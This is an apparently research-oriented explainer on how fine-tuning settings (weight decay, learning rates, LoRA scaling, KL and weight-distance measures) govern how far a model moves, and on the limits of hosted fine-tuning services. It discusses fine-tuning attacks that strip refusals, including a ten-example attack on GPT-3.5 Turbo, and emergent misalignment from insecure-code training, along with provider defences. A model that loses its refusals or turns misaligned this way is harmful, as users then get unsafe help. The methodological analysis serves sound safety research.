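
With a constant learning rate of 1e-5 and PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − lr × λ, or 1 − 0.0000001. Over the whole run, the decay removes:

```
share removed ≈ λ × summed learning rate = 0.01 × 0.00375 = 0.0000375
```

Over the run, weight decay shrinks a weight by about 0.004%, or 0.002% if the learning rate falls linearly to zero. A weight of 0.02 loses 7.5e-7, less than a tenth of one full Adam step. The *time constant* of the decay is the number of steps in which a weight with no other updates would shrink to 37% of its size. It equals 1 / (lr × λ), which is ten million steps here. If the software stores the weights only in bfloat16, ordinary rounding cancels the decay.

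At each step, AdamW's weight decay shrinks a weight w by the learning rate times λ|w|. With λ = 0.01 and a weight of 0.02, that is 0.0002 times the learning rate. A steady gradient moves the same weight by the full learning rate, which is 5,000 times as far. Raising the learning rate or training for longer doesn't change this ratio, because both increase the two movements equally.

### When the learning rate multiplies the decay

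The calculation depends on PyTorch's convention of multiplying the decay by the learning rate. Under Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, a decay of 0.01 with a constant schedule would remove 1% of every weight at each step and 98% over 375 steps. optimi has an option to apply decay without multiplying it by the learning rate, with a warning that the default of 0.01 will probably be too high. MosaicML calls PyTorch's handling of decay and learning-rate schedules a "fundamental bug" in its *Decoupled Weight Decay* documentation and recommends its own optimizer.

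Researchers use both conventions. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) trained a GPT model with a decay of 1e-4 that was independent of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1e-5, PyTorch would need a coefficient of 10 to shrink the weights as quickly.

In PyTorch, a search over learning rates at a fixed decay coefficient also varies how fast the weights shrink. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier advice to tune the two settings together so that their product stays constant. People who copy a decay coefficient from pretraining usually don't follow this advice. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as the usual pretraining value and reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama-2 model at a peak learning rate of 2e-4. Fine-tuning at 1e-5 with a coefficient of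 0.1 makes the decay 20 times slower than it would be at 2e-4. Matching the original speed would take a coefficient of 2.

### The same setting in plain Adam

If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data and the input embeddings are separate from the output layer, the loss gradient for that token's input embedding is exactly zero. AdamW's weight decay would still shrink the embedding by 0.004% over the example run.

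In Adam with an L2 penalty, a weight of 0.02 in that embedding gets its whole gradient from the penalty, 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Adam rescales this steady gradient to a full step towards zero, and 375 such steps would remove 19% of the weight. The actual reduction is about 18%, because the penalty gradient shrinks with the weight while the second moment still includes the larger early values.

Lowering the penalty coefficient hardly helps. At 0.0001 the penalty gradient is 2e-6, still 200 times epsilon, so Adam takes almost the same steps. Smaller weights lose a larger share of their value, and an unused weight of 0.001 would end the run close to zero.

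Weights that do have a loss gradient shrink less. The table shows how much a weight of 0.02 shrinks on average over the example run when its loss gradient is pure noise.

| Typical size of the loss gradient | Adam with L2 penalty of 0.01 | AdamW with decay of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.004% |
| 1e-4 | 16% | 0.004% |
| 1e-3 | 3.6% | 0.004% |
| 1e-2 | 0.4% | 0.004% |

In a large model, most weights are near the top of the table. With 7 billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, the typical loss gradient is 1.2e-5, but the penalty gradient for a weight of 0.02 is 17 times as large. Most weights would then move toward zero at nearly full speed, regardless of the data. Gradient clipping wouldn't prevent this, because PyTorch's Adam adds the penalty after clipping.

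Adam and AdamW both have a setting named `weight_decay`, so it is easy to confuse Adam's L2 penalty with AdamW's decoupled decay. Recent versions of PyTorch run the same function for both, with a flag that decouples the decay for AdamW. A user in the forum thread *Weight_decay in torch.Adam* noticed that the documentation for plain Adam seemed to describe the decoupled version, although the code applied an L2 penalty. If a paper reports "Adam with weight decay 0.01", the reader needs to see the code to know which method it used.

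### Towards zero or towards the starting model

In full fine-tuning, both methods pull the weights towards zero. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) describes weight decay as a prior assumption that the weights are distributed around zero. That assumption is reasonable for a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained model has useful weights far from zero. Strong decay would move the model away from its starting point even if the new data required no change, and would erase some of what it had learned, perhaps including its refusals.

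In LoRA the same setting pulls towards the starting model. Software normally decays only the weights it trains, as *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) points out, so the frozen weights stay as they are. The thin matrices A and B shrink towards zero, and their product, the learned change, shrinks about twice as fast as either one. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) gives the share removed per step:

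```
1 − (1 − lr × λ)² ≈ 2 × lr × λ
```

At a learning rate of 1e-4 and a decay of 0.01, weight decay shrinks the learned change by a fraction of 2e-6 per step. Over 375 steps, it would remove at most 0.075% of that change. This pulls the model toward its original weights, which suits a researcher who wants to stay close to them, but the effect is negligible. *Stable-LoRA* deliberately shrinks matrix A early in training, at a rate independent of the learning rate, because ordinary decay would be much too slow.

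### Penalties on distance from the starting weights

A penalty can also measure the distance from the starting weights directly, which works in full fine-tuning too:

```
loss = task loss + μ/2 × sum of (w − starting w)²
```

The penalty's gradient is zero at the start and grows in proportion to the distance a weight has moved. The embedding of an unused token stays unchanged, even in plain Adam, because its gradient is zero for both the task loss and the penalty.

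For a weight that the task does push, the penalty eventually balances the loss gradient. With a steady loss gradient of 1.2e-5 and a μ of 0.01, they balance at a distance of 0.0012. Without the penalty, the weight would move 0.00375 in the example run. The balance point doesn't depend on the learning rate, although a very short run may end before the weight reaches it.

If the software instead applies the pull outside Adam's rescaling, as AdamW does with weight decay, the same coefficient has almost no effect. Even at a distance of 0.00375, the pull is only about 0.00004 of a full step. A distance penalty therefore also needs a coefficient that suits the optimizer. (Averaging the weights during training and penalising changes in the model's outputs are different restraints, and this arithmetic does not apply to them.)

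Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, indirectly compared pulling weights towards zero with pulling them towards their pretrained values. In a toy regression with 400 dimensions, they fitted a large pretraining dataset and then fitted the remaining error on a few fine-tuning points. Penalising the size of the second fit, which is the distance from the pretrained solution, worked better than mixing in pretraining data. In a language model, weight decay did not significantly improve the loss and did worse than mixing in pretraining data. One possible reason is that weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in the toy regression pulled them towards the pretrained solution.

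### Measurements in fine-tuning and pretraining

The language-model test used a 150-million-parameter model that was trained on its target data only at the end of a 1,024-step run. Changing the weight decay had a small and noisy effect on the loss. Kotha and Liang also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on demonstrations of web navigation, where tuning the decay improved the score by less than 2%. Mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%.

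Han and colleagues varied the decay much more widely, using values of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 in 216 fine-tuning runs on models with 1.5 billion parameters, with several learning rates and batch sizes. If these runs used the same schedule as the paper's other fine-tuning experiments, the non-zero decays would have shrunk a weight with no gradient by between 0.06% and 67%. The researchers used the runs to show that stronger decay during *pretraining* led to better results after fine-tuning, and they did not report a separate effect of the fine-tuning decay. Two base models with different pretraining decay may therefore respond differently to identical fine-tuning.

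Results for LoRA are sparse. *BiLoRA* (2024) tested decays from 0 to 0.2 in AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, on three language-understanding tasks. Scores on all three were 0.7 to 2.2 points lower at 0.2 than at zero, though some of the difference may be chance because each setting has only one score. On the one task with published loss curves, decay did not close the gap between training and test loss. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA for 500 steps and found that stronger decay concentrated the learned change in fewer directions. For decay to have a visible effect in so few steps, the product of learning rate and decay must have been well above the 1e-6 in the LoRA example.

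Weight decay can have a strong effect in pretraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models from scratch for 8 or 16 epochs on the same 200 million tokens. The best decay coefficients were between 0.8 and 3.2, at learning rates of 1e-3 to 3e-3. The corresponding time constants are about 210 to 420 steps, compared with ten million in the example run. Without such strong decay, the larger models overfitted. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), decay gave no benefit in a single epoch but improved the final results after 96 epochs on a smaller dataset.

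Even in pretraining, decay may work mainly by changing the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model with a decay of 0.1, and reproduced its loss curve without decay by adjusting only the learning rate. Shrinking the weights by 0.004% is too small a change to have this effect.

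### When the phrase describes a real restraint

A reader can estimate the effect of weight decay in a paper that uses AdamW by multiplying the decay coefficient by the learning rate summed over all steps, and doubling the result for LoRA. In the 375-step example, PyTorch's coefficient would have to be about 28 for decay to remove 10% of a weight that received no other updates. It would have to be about 1.4 to remove 10% of a LoRA change over the same number of steps at a learning rate of 1e-4. The usual values of 0.01 to 0.1 are far below both.

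In full fine-tuning, even a large product of learning rate, decay coefficient and number of steps does not keep the model close to the original, because decay pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their original values. If a model kept its refusals after a short run with a decay of 0.01, the decay is very unlikely to be the reason. Repeating the run with the decay set to zero would test this directly. With AdamW, the two models should be nearly identical apart from ordinary variation between runs.

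## Measuring how far a run moved the model

Batch size, schedule and epsilon can each change the total movement by a large factor, while weight decay has little effect in a short AdamW run. The table shows the combined effects for five runs that a paper would describe the same way, as "learning rate 1e-5, 1,000 examples, 3 epochs".

| Run | Steps | Summed learning rate | Possible travel per weight | Share of a weight of 0.02 |
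|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 8, constant rate | 375 | 3.75e-3 | 3.75e-3 | 19% |
| Batch 8, linear decay | 375 | 1.9e-3 | 1.9e-3 | 9% |
| Batch 64, constant rate | 48 | 4.8e-4 | 4.8e-4 | 2.4% |
| Batch 64, 100 warmup steps | 48 | 1.2e-4 | 1.2e-4 | 0.6% |
| Batch 8, constant rate, epsilon 1e-5, tiny gradients | 375 | 3.75e-3 | 4.4e-5 | 0.2% |

The first run could move a weight 85 times as far as the last, although their learning rates add up to the same total. Possible travel assumes that a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size at every step, so most real weights move less. All five runs train every weight, with the usual betas, bias correction and 32-bit weights. The first four use an epsilon of 1e-8, and their gradients are far larger than that. The last run has 7 billion weights and a constant gradient norm of 0.01, spread evenly across them, so a typical gradient is 1.2e-7. If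 the norm started higher, the weights would move further in the early steps.

### What to collect from a paper or configuration

To place two published runs in such a table, a reader needs these settings for each:

- which weights the run trained and, for LoRA, the rank, the scaling factor alpha, the starting values and the layers
- the number of examples after filtering and packing, the examples per device, the accumulated pieces, the devices, and the epochs or step limit
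- the peak learning rate, the schedule, its final value, and the warmup in steps
- beta1, beta2, epsilon and its position, bias correction, weight decay and the clipping limit
- the library and its version, and the number format of the weights

Papers rarely give all of these. Where one is missing, a reader can calculate the result for each plausible value. An unnamed schedule leaves the summed learning rate uncertain by a factor of two, and an unknown number of GPUs can leave it uncertain by a factor of eight. If the ranges for two runs overlap, the papers don't show which run could have moved its weights further. A training log removes most of this uncertainty, because the reader can add up the learning rates it lists.

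### Distance from the starting weights

Comparing the weights from before and after training shows how far they moved. For each weight matrix, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. Dividing this distance by the original matrix's L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, gives the relative distance.

*RAFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with less forgetting, gives relative distances for SmolLM3-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. The mean was 0.0524 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0458 with the paper's method. In a matrix with weights typically around 0.02 in size, a relative distance of 0.0524 means a typical change of about 0.001 per weight.

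The distance also shows how much of the possible travel a run used:

```
typical movement = L2 distance / √(number of weights)
share used       = typical movement / summed learning rate
```

In a 375-step run at a constant learning rate, steady gradients give a share of 1 and pure noise gives about 0.05. The last run in the table has a share of 0.012. When the share is far below 0.05, something has made the updates smaller, such as a large epsilon, gradients that shrank early, or rounding in bfloat16. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this rounding was why reinforcement learning had seemed to change only a few of a model's weights. When the training was repeated with 32-bit numbers, the changes were no longer sparse and the model performed just as well.

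It is best to log the distance separately for each layer, because weights differ in size and Adam does not scale its steps to match. A full step of 1e-5 is 1% of a weight of 0.001, 0.05% of a weight of 0.02, and only 0.001% of a weight of 1, a common value in the normalization layers that rescale a model's internal signals. Over the first run in the table, a steady gradient could turn a weight of 0.001 into −0.00275 but would change a weight of 1 by less than 0.4%. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, so the same absolute change has a larger relative effect on the output where the weights are small. Two models with different typical weights can therefore change by different amounts under identical settings.

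### Why LoRA learning rates are not comparable

With LoRA, the distance has to come from the combined matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, writes it as:

```
new weights = frozen weights + (alpha / rank) × B × A
```

The learning rate applies to the numbers in LoRA's matrices A and B, but the model's behaviour depends on their product. For example, with a weight matrix 4,096 wide, a rank of 32, an alpha of 32 and a learning rate of 1e-4, A starts with random numbers between −1/64 and 1/64, and B, as usual, starts with zeros. The first step changes each number in B to plus or minus 1e-4. Each full weight then changes by the sum of 32 products, which is about 2.5e-5 if they all have the same sign and 5e-6 if their signs are random. A step of full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 1e-5 changes each weight by an amount between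 these two values, although its learning rate is ten times lower.

Doubling alpha doubles these first changes at the same learning rate. Halving alpha while doubling only B's learning rate leaves training unchanged, apart from the effect of epsilon. A also moves, and after about 100 steps in a steady direction it has changed by as much as its typical starting value. From then on, the product of B and A grows faster than the summed learning rate.

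In experiments by Thinking Machines, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The company's *lora primer* warns that people often keep the old rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found the same ratio when training a classifier for unsafe prompts, with best rates of 5e-5 for LoRA and 5e-6 for full fine-tuning. The paper's main comparison used rates fixed in advance, 2e-4 for LoRA and 2e-5 for full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning was 2.1 percentage points ahead. But at those rates LoRA was 3.4 points below its own best validation accuracy and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below, so the learning rates could account for the whole lead.

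The factor of ten compares the learning rates that work best for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so it can't convert a LoRA rate into a distance. Even that comparison may not hold when B starts with random numbers and A with zeros, the reverse of the usual arrangement. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) argues that the best LoRA rate may then carry over to full fine-tuning if the scaling factor in front of the product of B and A is 1. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the best rates matched under this arrangement in runs that trained only a model's last block.

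### Measuring the change in outputs

Equal distances can change a model's behaviour by very different amounts, so a comparison should include the outputs. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For the next token it is:

```
KL(original || tuned) = sum over tokens of p_original × ln(p_original / p_tuned)
```

Suppose that after a harmful request the original model begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and that after fine-tuning each has a probability of 50%:

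```
0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37
```

If fine-tuning had lowered "Sorry" only to 80%, the result would be 0.04, and with no change it would be zero. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51. The version above, which weights each token by the original model's probabilities, is the *forward* KL, and the swapped version is the *reverse* KL.

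To compare two runs, one can have the original model answer a fixed set of prompts, then feed these answers to the original and to each fine-tuned model. The measure for each run is the KL divergence between the original's and the fine-tuned model's predictions, averaged over all tokens. A derivation in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) implies that if only the probability of each written token is available, the average of ln(p_original / p_tuned) estimates the same quantity with more noise.

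Averaging KL divergence over all the tokens in an answer can hide that a model has stopped refusing. If the change from 90% to 50% affects only the first token of a 200-token answer, the average is 0.0018 per token. A model that now writes "I apologise" instead of "Sorry", however, can have a high KL divergence and still refuse every harmful request. It helps to report the first few tokens separately, and to keep harmful requests, ordinary questions and prompts from the training task in separate sets.

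### What to hold equal

A fair comparison holds some measure of training equal, and the choice affects which explanations remain open.

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | The size of each step |
| Summed learning rate | How much of the possible travel the weights use |
| Distance between weights | The direction of the change and the layers it affects |
| Training loss | The path to that loss, and behaviour outside the training data |
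| KL divergence | Which answers changed, and behaviour on other prompts |

Researchers can set the steps and the summed learning rate in advance. For the other three, they need to save checkpoints during both runs and compare checkpoints that match on the chosen measure. Matching the training loss works best when both runs use the same data, because a loss of 1.0 may be low for one dataset and high for another. Matching KL divergence on harmful requests would remove some of the effect that a safety experiment is meant to measure, because lost refusals contribute to the divergence. Matching on ordinary prompts largely avoids this.

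### Evidence on which measure predicts forgetting

Several recent papers study *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated experiments in which fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting, changing only the learning rate and batch size. Both runs in each pair below trained on the same data for two epochs. The fourth column is the high-rate run's summed learning rate divided by the low-rate run's, and the last two give the average change, in percentage points, on tests of other abilities.

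| Model and new task | Low rate | High rate | Ratio of summed rates | Change, low rate | Change, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 1e-5, batch 16 | 5e-5, batch 64 | 1.3 | −1.4 | −10.7 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 1e-5, batch 16 | 5e-5, batch 128 | 0.6 | +0.6 | −33.0 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 5e-6, batch 32 | 5e-5, batch 128 | 2.5 | −1.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 2e-5, batch 16 | 1e-4, batch 128 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −24.0 |
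| Llama 1B, instruction following | 2e-5, batch 16 | 1e-4, batch 128 | 0.6 | −3.9 | −20.8 |

In three of the five pairs, the run that forgot far more had the *smaller* summed learning rate. Gains on the new task were mostly similar, though on general knowledge the low-rate runs learned more and forgot less. The summed learning rate is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting when the batch size also changes.

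Gradient noise may explain part of this. If noise dominates, the movement shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, as the square-root rule assumes. By that calculation, the high-rate run in each of the five pairs moved its weights 1.8 to 5 times as far as the low-rate run.

The paper's measurements do not obviously support this explanation. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that didn't require testing old abilities. They tracked the training loss and three measures of weight change, in absolute and relative terms: the sum of all changes, the L2 distance and the largest single change. None differed noticeably between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. They report this in one sentence without numbers, so it is hard to know how large a difference they would have noticed.

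Other work supports the finding about training loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on dialogue data at several learning rates, each held constant after warmup. At the same training loss, the models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original ones. Over the first 100 steps of one model, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while each further increase in step size brought a smaller additional drop in loss, so larger steps rotated the representations more for the same drop in loss.

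Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight changes can't trivially explain the gap, because all the models reached the same loss. But two models can reach the same loss at different distances from their starting weights, so the equal losses don't show whether the high-rate models had also moved further.

At low learning rates, the learning rate summed over steps tracks how much the model learns. In the 2026 paper by Marek and colleagues, a small model trained on English was then trained on Spanish to a fixed loss. Once the learning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps needed, so their product stayed constant, and lowering the rate further brought no added benefit. Higher rates caused more forgetting at the same Spanish loss.

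Shenfeld and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of measures. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on clothing. They used several training methods and 15 learning rates, with about 500 runs and checkpoints for each method. For each measure, they fitted a curve relating it to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

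| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm or weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The KL divergence was measured on digit images, yet it predicted how much the model forgot about clothing images. A further experiment suggests that the link is more than a correlation. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so Shenfeld and colleagues could choose the correct labels that stayed closest to the original model's outputs. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, including reinforcement learning.

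The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the R² of 0.96, but that result comes from this small image network. For a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the estimates. Their table of alternative measures covers only the image network.

Attempts to prevent forgetting by limiting KL divergence have had mixed results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) compared ways of teaching new facts from documents to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did little to protect instruction following, mathematics or coding. Their method instead trains the model mainly to minimize KL divergence from the predictions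 its original version makes after reading the earlier part of a document. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and over 25 in mathematics, while their method kept both drops below 5 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) treats output KL as an incomplete predictor of forgetting, and instead measures damage to the attention heads that a model uses for a task.

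KL divergence on the new task is the best-supported single measure so far, but these studies mostly tested it against general abilities, which can change differently from refusals. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, its score on a test of refusing harmful prompts fell by 12 points, while its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by 0.2. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, a higher learning rate on ordinary instruction data lowered a safety score slightly and a helpfulness score much more. A safety experiment therefore has to test refusals directly, even if the two runs match on KL divergence.

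## Experiments run through hosted fine-tuning services

The comparisons described so far need each run's learning rates, saved checkpoints or weights. A *hosted fine-tuning service* provides only some of these. The researcher uploads a dataset, a company trains its own model on it, and the researcher can then send prompts to the new model but never receives its weights. Qi and colleagues used such a service for their ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

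### What a researcher can set and see

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists three training settings for a supervised job: the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. Each defaults to "auto", which means that the service chooses the value. For contrast, the table also gives the settings of a run on an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports all of that run's settings except the betas and epsilon.

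| | OpenAI, supervised job | Kaczér and colleagues, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 to 50, or automatic | 1 |
| Batch size | 1 to 256, or automatic | 16 (4 examples, 4 accumulated pieces) |
| Learning rate | multiplier above 0, or automatic | 1e-4 |
| Schedule | no setting | 5 warmup steps, then linear decay |
| Optimizer | no setting | AdamW, 8-bit version |
| Betas and epsilon | no setting | not listed |
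| Weight decay | no setting | 0.01 |
| Adapter type | no setting | LoRA, rank 32, alpha 64 |
| Checkpoints | some, for prompting only | any step, with weights |

Readers can calculate from the right-hand column that 5,400 examples take 338 steps and that the learning rates over those steps add up to about 0.017. They can also calculate the number of steps from the OpenAI column, provided the service doesn't pack examples together, but not the sum of the learning rates.

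Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, a reference for its Azure cloud, describes a similar arrangement for training on preferred and rejected answers, with a batch size that the service picks by default and a scaling factor for the learning rate. In Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, the user's own code instead calls each optimizer step and passes Adam's learning rate, betas and epsilon, so researchers can report them. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, so the adapter type is also known.

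After a supervised job, OpenAI returns the batch size, learning-rate multiplier and number of epochs it used. The job record also has fields for the random seed, the number of trained tokens and the result files. Researchers should save this record, because readers can't learn the values from a methods section that lists them as "auto".

Schreiber and Goldstein list three limits of OpenAI's service: no intermediate checkpoints, no control over settings such as batch size, and no view of the loss during training. OpenAI's current documentation, however, describes a batch-size setting and a command that lists a job's checkpoints. The service saves checkpoints only at the end of each epoch, so a one-epoch run still has no intermediate checkpoint to test.

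One workaround for finding the point where behaviour changed was to split the data and train on one part after another in separate jobs. Small parts produced no measurable change, and large parts skipped over that point. A chain of jobs also probably differs from one long job, because each job may restart the learning-rate schedule and reset Adam's running averages to zero.

The available settings also change over time. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, a user noticed that OpenAI's reference listed only the number of epochs, and another replied that the service now handled the other hyperparameters internally. A paper from that period may omit the batch size because users could not set it.

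### Access in late 2026

OpenAI announces in *Supervised fine-tuning* that it is winding down its fine-tuning platform. It says that organisations that had never used the platform lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with every model fine-tuned from them.

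OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives an earlier shutdown date, October 23, 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Many published experiments on these models will therefore soon be impossible to repeat, if they aren't already. Anyone who still has access to a fine-tuned model from a published study should save its replies to a broad set of prompts before then.

### A multiplier gives only ratios

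OpenAI multiplies the researcher's number by a base learning rate that it does not publish:

```
learning rate = multiplier × base rate
```

If two jobs on the same model differ only in the learning-rate multiplier, 0.5 in one and 2 in the other, the second has four times the learning rate at every step and four times the total over the run, because both follow the same hidden schedule. If the optimizer is Adam or AdamW, a steady gradient could move a weight four times as far in the second job.

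OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier doesn't give an absolute rate, so a multiplier of 1 could mean 1e-5 or 1e-4. Even if OpenAI published the base rate, a reader would need to know whether the service trains all the weights or a LoRA adapter, since the best rates for the two differ by a factor of about ten. The base rate may also vary between models, so a multiplier of 1 could mean different learning rates on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

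Ratios can also be misleading when jobs differ in their number of steps. If the service has a hidden warmup of 100 steps followed by a constant rate, a 375-step job has about ten times as many steps as a 39-step job but 42 times the summed learning rate.

### When automatic settings change the treatment

In the forum thread *Learning Rate Multiplier Values*, a user says that the automatic multiplier might be 2 or 0.2, depending on the model, the training file and the other settings. A November 2023 job record in the same thread lists nine epochs, a batch size of 1 and a multiplier of 2.

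Suppose a researcher tests whether 1,000 harmful examples do more damage than 100, and leaves all the settings on automatic. For the 100-example file, the service uses the values from that record. For the 1,000-example file, it uses three epochs, a batch size of 4 and the same multiplier.

| | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 9 | 3 |
| Batch size | 1 | 4 |
| Steps | 900 | 750 |
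| Times the model sees each example | 9 | 3 |

The smaller dataset now gets more steps than the larger one. If both models are equally harmful, the researcher may conclude that 100 examples are enough, when the service has compensated for the smaller dataset by training on it for longer. With three epochs and a batch size of 4 for both datasets, the smaller one would have had 75 steps.

Tuning each job by hand can cause the same problem. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises users to raise the learning rate multiplier if the model doesn't seem to be converging, and to train for one or two fewer epochs if its answers become less varied than expected. This advice is reasonable for building a product, but in an experiment it could lead to a higher learning rate for the harmful data than for the control because the harmful answers were harder to learn.

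### GPT-4o at a reduced learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein used the multiplier to test whether a lower learning rate causes less emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They then trained it on insecure code again at a much lower rate. The models completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

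At the default rate, the insecure-code model scored 2.38 points below the control. At the lower rate, the gap shrank by 76.5% to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task.

The paper describes the lower rate as 0.03 times the default but doesn't give the multiplier sent to OpenAI. If the automatic multiplier was 2, 0.03 times the default means a multiplier of 0.06. If 0.03 was the multiplier itself, the rate fell by a factor of about 67 from an automatic value of 2, or about 7 from 0.2. Someone repeating the test would have to guess which multiplier to use.

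Assuming the same epochs, batch size and schedule, the paper's description implies that the summed learning rate was 3% of its default value. The model still learned nearly the whole task. The default run could therefore have moved each weight up to 33 times as far as the run with the lower rate. The difference was probably smaller, because gradients shrink once a model has fitted its data.

The result shows that the dataset alone did not determine how misaligned GPT-4o became, since the model learned the task with much less misalignment at one learning rate or more. One run is enough to establish this, but not to estimate the size of the effect reliably. The reported p-value, below 10^-15, comes from comparing individual completions, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs, which can be large. Two seeds of one open model in the same study had gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points.

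The size of the original gap is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports alignment scores of 77.0% for the insecure-code GPT-4o and 90.4% for the control. If these are the ten-point scores expressed as percentages, the original gap was 1.34 points instead of 2.38, and narrowing it to 0.56 would be a 58% reduction. It is also unclear whether the control used the lower learning rate. If it didn't, the remaining gap reflects differences in both data and learning rate.

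Schreiber and Goldstein call 76.5% a lower bound on what is achievable. They estimate that trying several learning rates would remove 85 to 95% of the misalignment, but label this an extrapolation from their open models. A second run at the same setting could just as easily fall below 76.5%.

### What a provider could add without users knowing

A service can also change the training itself. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences that a provider could apply to every job, using open Qwen models and four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They asked each fine-tuned model 24 general questions to measure emergent misalignment, and held-out questions on the topic of its training data to check whether it had learned the narrow harmful task.

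The table averages the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both columns give the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned but coherent.

| Change during training | General questions | Trained topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on changes in internal activations | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| "Evil" direction added to the activations | 0.8% | 22.8% |
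| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% extra harmless data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% extra harmless data, chosen by loss | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The two "evil" methods supply the bad trait during training through an added direction or prompt, so training should change the weights less in that direction. The provider removes the added direction or prompt when training ends. Kaczér and colleagues chose harmless data by selecting answers on which an aligned model had much lower loss than models already misaligned by other datasets. They then removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

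Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between the best methods mean little. The ranking also depends on the model. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the system prompt and the selected data both reduced the average from about 30% to 4.5%.

Suppose a provider mixes 5% selected harmless data into every job. A researcher uploads harmful legal advice, and the model learns to give it but almost never misbehaves on general questions. The 270 examples the provider added cause this resistance to emergent misalignment, but the researcher, who never saw them, would naturally attribute it to the model. Kaczér and colleagues studied what providers could do rather than current practice, and OpenAI's settings would not reveal such a step.

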